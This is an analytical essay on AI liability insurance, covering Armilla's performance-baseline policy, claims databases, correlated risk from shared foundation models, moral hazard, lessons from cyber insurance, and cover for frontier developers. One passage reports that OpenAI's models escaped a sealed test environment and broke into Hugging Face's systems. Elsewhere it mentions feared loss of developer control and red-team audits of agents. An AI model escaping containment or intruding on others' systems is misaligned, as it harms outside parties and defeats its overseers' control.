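Armilla tries to fill this gap with court records. Its *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* describes a database of 189 American cases and enforcement actions dating back to 2012. The firm uses it to study which industries attract claims, how courts calculate damages and how they divide liability between companies. But 189 matters spread over more than a decade and many industries include few examples of any one kind. Databases also differ in what they include. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, for example, cites more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025.

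RAND's counts suggest that much of this record concerns risks other than AI underperformance. Of RAND's 249 generative AI cases, 150 are intellectual property and training suits, and a developer can lose a copyright suit over a model that performs exactly as promised. Hinton reports that in a separate database of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599, or 84 percent, concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Many of these come from people who use a working tool to deceive others.

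That leaves 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents of other kinds, plus any misinformation caused by hallucinations. Only some of them will involve a system that performed worse than expected. Companies that deploy AI rather than build it barely appear in the data, according to Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

Few recorded claims may mean few losses, but companies may also be settling complaints privately. RAND also cautions that confirmation of the incidents is incomplete. An insurer cannot calculate a claim rate from the counts because they leave out the number of AI systems that ran without trouble.

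How a system is used may predict the cost of a claim better than a test score. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that underwriters should treat a system's autonomy as a primary factor in the price. A model that can send payments is a much larger risk than the same model drafting text for a supervised employee. Testudo prices largely on such facts. Its chief executive told S&P Global that it looks at the supplier of the underlying model, the application and the customer's business. If a system's use matters more than its error rate, Testudo's quick quotes could be as accurate as Armilla's technical reviews. Neither company has published the claims data needed to compare them.

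### When many policyholders depend on one model

So far the calculation has treated each policyholder separately. Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the danger that one event will cause claims from many policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim, and collects $20 million in annual premiums. Expected losses are $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will face between 4 and 16 claims in about 19 years out of 20, and the premiums will easily cover them. Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on one foundation model (a general-purpose model that many products are built on), which has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that leads to a claim from every company. Expected losses are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion, or 50 years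 of premiums, in a year when the fault occurs.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. The same faulty update might ruin a legal research tool but barely affect a retailer's chatbot. Armilla's policy is still particularly sensitive to a shared fault because underperformance triggers payment. Scattered errors by systems performing normally may not qualify, but a bad update could push many systems below their baselines in the same week. The $5 million limit per model caps what each policyholder can recover, but not how many policyholders can claim.

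Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem in AI insurance. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price an AI supplier's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". RAND adds that attackers could exploit the same weakness in many systems, and that a single court ruling could make a common use of AI unlawful for many companies at once. Testing individual models would not reveal this legal risk.

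Insurers can limit the damage by recording which foundation model each customer uses and restricting how much cover they sell on any one model. Zhu recommends this kind of analysis, along with stress tests, caps on total AI losses and reinsurance, which passes part of the loss to other insurers. Armilla's technical reviews should give it the information to do this, but neither it nor Chaucer has published its exposure to particular models. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, Armilla's technology chief, Baiju Devani, has said that AI will cause systemic events and that the open questions are when they will happen and whether underwriting can keep pace.

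Insurers can price AI risks without a record of past disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Cyber insurers also relied on scenarios and catastrophe models before they had long claims histories. But CSIS draws a less encouraging lesson from that history than Abraham and Sharkey do, noting that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. Chaucer could use a scenario to calculate what it would lose if a widely used model failed, but it would still have to guess how likely that was.

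## Whether insurance can make AI safer

Insurers have helped to make earlier technologies safer. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities usually turn its model safety codes into law. Insurers reinforce the codes by basing prices partly on how strictly each community enforces them. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, established in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI, cites both precedents to argue that insurance could do the same for AI. Scholars call it "regulation by insurance" when insurers change policyholders' conduct through prices, conditions and refusals of cover.

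Insurance can also make people less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a company expects $60,000 a year in claims over its chatbot, and better testing would cost $20,000 and halve them. Without insurance, testing saves the company $30,000 in claims, a net gain of $10,000. With insurance at a fixed price, the company still pays for the testing, but the insurer keeps the savings. The company has a financial reason to test only if the insurer cuts its premium by more than $20,000 or makes testing a condition of cover.

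*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to say when insurers overcome this problem. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco competitor of Armilla. AIUC did not fund the article but could benefit from laws that send business to specialist AI insurers. Trout compares insurance with liability alone, and counts insurance as a success only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

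For a policy like Armilla's to pass that test, five things must be true:

- Companies have a reason to buy cover, because the law makes them liable for harm or because customers demand proof of insurance.
- Insurers can tell a safer system from a more dangerous one.
- Insurers profit by reducing the risk, and not only by pricing it, excluding it or fighting claims.
- Policyholders change their conduct in response.
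- The insured harms are the ones the public most needs reduced.

### Who has a reason to buy cover

Weil and Arnold (2025) argued to a California working group on frontier AI that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks unless the law also makes them liable, because a company that owes nothing for a harm has little reason to insure against it. Even liability may not be enough. A start-up with $500,000 in assets cannot pay a $5 million judgment, so insurance against that judgment would mainly protect the people the start-up harmed. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and the usual remedy is a law that requires it to buy insurance.

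Companies that train AI models have less incentive to make them safer when their contracts limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a business paid $200,000 for a year's access and lost $3 million because of the model's wrong answers, it could recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI. This gives the business a strong reason to buy a policy like Armilla's, but OpenAI has less reason to insure against the same failure.

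Even where the law does not require AI vendors to carry insurance, customers can ask for it, and Armilla says large corporate buyers already do. But AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not have demanded proof of insurance beforehand.

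New liability laws could change who needs insurance. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. A law like that would give frontier developers a much stronger reason to insure. Its effect on Armilla is harder to predict, because injured outsiders might sue the developer instead of the company that used the model. An Ohio bill would weaken developers' reason to insure. If a developer's system had passed an approved safety check, courts would presume the developer was not liable for the harms the check covered.

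Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that stricter liability could raise the price of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is meant to protect. Trout still favours liability without proof of fault for catastrophic harm, because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal argument. He points to workers' compensation, which American states made employers' responsibility in the 1910s. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better technology also contributed.

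### What insurers can see, and the record of cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers largely failed to do this, and that AI insurance will fail for the same reasons.

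Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, found that cyber insurers relied mainly on questionnaires to assess customers' security. A company that encrypts its data badly can truthfully give the same answer as one that encrypts it well. Because insurers could not tell such companies apart, most based premiums on revenue and industry, and companies learned that better security would not save them money. Insurers did not anticipate the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

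Competition weakened the checks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light, since a demanding insurer could lose business to an easier one. According to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's full study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. Those payments arguably helped finance the attacks the insurers covered.

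Trout replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that measure standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers require it, but note that a company may turn it on for most accounts and forget the old ones.

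The two sides interpret cyber insurers' profits differently. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims and related defence costs came to only 32.4 percent of American cyber premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers priced the overall risk well, but concedes that it is weak evidence of how well they priced individual customers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to profit even without pricing individual customers well, because setting premiums by revenue and industry can keep an insurer solvent without making any customer more secure.

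Armilla tests the AI system itself. In *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026), an interview with Gemma Galdon-Clavell, Armilla's Philip Dawson argues for combining audits with insurance. Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas, an auditing firm that works with Armilla. An audit provides evidence of how a system behaves, and insurance attaches a financial consequence to the result. Galdon-Clavell argues that most safety work happens too early, before a system has real users, and that auditors should measure its effects in use. For language models in schools, Eticas has suggested that undetected cases of harm or drift should stay below 2 percent.

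Armilla's testing is a more direct check than a questionnaire, and it gives the company a better chance of telling good systems from bad ones than most cyber insurers had. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price performance guarantees in narrow fields where AI has been in use for some time, but they doubt that the method extends to the wider safety risks of systems that change quickly. Armilla also faces the commercial pressure they describe, because a customer who dislikes its tests can go to Testudo, which doesn't use them.

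### Reducing the risk, or only avoiding the claim

After an insurer sells a policy, it gains from any fall in the customer's risk. Trout adds that lower risk allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. But an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may not keep the benefit, because a rival that didn't pay for the work can then offer that customer a lower price.

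Liability insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm. After a cyberattack, the lawyers they supply sometimes stop investigators from recording what went wrong, because a plaintiff could use the findings in court. This lowers the expected damages but leaves the company and the insurer less able to prevent the next attack. Trout describes this practice, as do Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout proposes clearer liability and compulsory disclosure, which would leave less to hide and make prevention the better investment.

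Armilla's insurers face the same temptation. They could limit payouts by helping a customer fix its chatbot, but also by defending the lawsuit aggressively or disputing that the chatbot fell below its baseline. Such a dispute would save the insurers money without helping anyone the chatbot had misled. Armilla does not pay claims itself, and it has not said whether its commission rises when claims fall. If it does not, Armilla's main incentive to prevent harm is to keep its insurers' confidence.

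Many insurers avoid the problem by refusing to cover AI at all. Allen calls this regulating "by withdrawal", citing the wave of exclusion filings in 2026 as his main evidence. An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so a company can't regain cover by improving its tests. Allen worries most that businesses will use less AI as a result. Someone concerned only with preventing harm might worry less, since an uninsured company pays for its own mistakes and may become more cautious. But companies with few assets may take the same risks and leave their victims uncompensated.

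Allen proposes four remedies:

- A national database of AI incidents, with confidential voluntary reports modelled on aviation and compulsory reports of severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- A working group of state and federal officials to recommend limits on broad exclusions and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Government licences for independent organisations that check AI systems against common standards.
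- A federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after individual companies and an industry fund had paid their shares.

The proposal for licensed verifiers needs the most caution, partly because Fathom, the non-profit that devised it, also funded Allen's paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still depend on fees from companies that could choose a more lenient one. An insurer has a stronger reason to demand an honest report, because it loses money if the report is wrong.

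### What Armilla's trigger rewards

AIUC links insurance to safety more explicitly than Armilla does. To get cover, a company must meet AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and undergo independent tests every quarter. Auditors try to make the agents hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects companies whose agents pass to get better terms, as drivers do for cars with airbags.

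Some evidence from other fields suggests that insurance can improve safety. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30 percent safer. They were already safer than average when they signed up, so the result may not apply to reckless drivers or reckless software companies. Kvist's prediction about AI remains unconfirmed. Neither AIUC nor Armilla has published failure rates from before and after customers bought insurance.

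Much of the existing cover gives companies no incentive to reduce AI risk. An AIUC study with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies never designed for them, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. If an insurer has not priced that risk, it cannot offer a discount for reducing it. Armilla explicitly covers AI failures and charges for that cover, so it could offer such a discount.

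Armilla's insurers lose money when an AI system falls below its performance baseline, so they have reason to favour companies that monitor their systems, test updates before release and correct drift quickly. These are useful safety measures. But if the insurers pay nothing for errors at the normal rate, they have little reason to reward a company for lowering that rate.

A chatbot that stays at 85 percent accuracy makes three times as many errors as one that stays at 95 percent, but insurers should charge both companies the same premium if each chatbot is equally likely to fall below its own baseline and a fall would cost the same. Improving the weaker chatbot before its assessment could even raise its premium, because a higher baseline gives the company better protection and leaves the chatbot's accuracy more room to fall.

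The baseline limits moral hazard because it works rather like a deductible. The company still pays for claims from its ordinary errors, so the policy should not change how hard the company tries to prevent them.

Chaucer's refusal to insure systems it considers too prone to failure can make AI safer, but only up to a point. A chatbot that is right only 85 percent of the time might not get cover, and if its vendor's customers insist on insurance, the vendor must improve it or lose sales. Once the chatbot qualifies, though, a minimum standard gives the vendor no reason to improve it further. Trout similarly expects insurers to "raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar" where liability depends on carelessness and courts judge care by industry practice. Armilla could give vendors a reason to keep improving by charging less for better systems, but its prices are not public.

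The "all risks" wording of 2026 may have changed these incentives. If one costly hallucination is now enough for a payout, the insurers pay for ordinary errors and gain when customers make fewer of them. The customers would lose less from each error, and whether they became more or less careful would depend on how closely Armilla tied the premium to the error rate.

### Why the policy has little hold over frontier developers

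Trout expects insurers to improve safety least where other pressures already encourage care. For example, a retailer whose chatbot misleads customers will lose some of them whether or not it has insurance. He expects insurers to help most in preventing rare disasters that hurt outsiders, where customers exert little pressure and companies tend to ignore the danger. His review of research on pollution insurance offers some support for this view. He found that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse, while cover for events such as large oil spills appeared to reduce harm.

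Most of Armilla's published examples, such as misplaced orders and an invented refund policy, belong to the first group. Preventing them would help the people affected, but researchers worry most about failures such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Insurance can discourage accidents, but a company cannot buy liability cover for its own deliberate attacks.

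The policy is also small by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, 60 times Armilla's $25 million limit per organisation. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. As a much smaller firm, Armilla may examine a $25 million policy more closely than a large insurer would. But the threat of losing that cover would hardly influence a company facing billions of dollars in claims.

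Armilla's named customers and published scenarios mostly involve businesses that use AI or sell specialised applications. Its insurers can ask such a business to add human review or stop using an unreliable model, but they cannot ask the model's developer to change how it trains the next one. They also cannot easily pass the cost of a claim back to the developer. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover from a supplier, but the liability cap in the supplier's contract still applies. If Armilla charged more for products built on riskier models, it might shift some purchases towards safer ones, but one small insurer's prices would have little effect on a developer with millions of users.

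Frontier developers have trouble finding enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Another option is a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive can help a company manage its money, but it lacks the independence to restrain its parent.

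Trout would therefore require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would not let them use captives. Ordinary insurers would probably not offer that much. After talking with them, he expects them to charge premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to offer little or no cover much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year.

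Trout would prefer AI developers to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others and to fund safety research that helps them all. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could compel insurers to create a joint pool. American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer. One of them, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout notes that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. A government report had put it at one in 20,000.

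The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, while a single AI model can run inside thousands of businesses and change several times a year. A mutual with only a few members would also spread losses poorly. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such rare and enormous losses, and bases his argument on the inspections and research that insurers would undertake with so much money at risk. His argument therefore depends heavily on the members' willingness to police one another. They compete fiercely, which might make them strict, but they would also share an interest in keeping safety requirements cheap.

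Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude catastrophic AI risk or limit how much cover they sell for it, as they did with catastrophic cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff consider direct regulation the only viable way to change how companies safeguard their models, and want governments to require audits, tests and reports of AI harm now. Trout also supports compulsory transparency, but as a way to make insurance work better.
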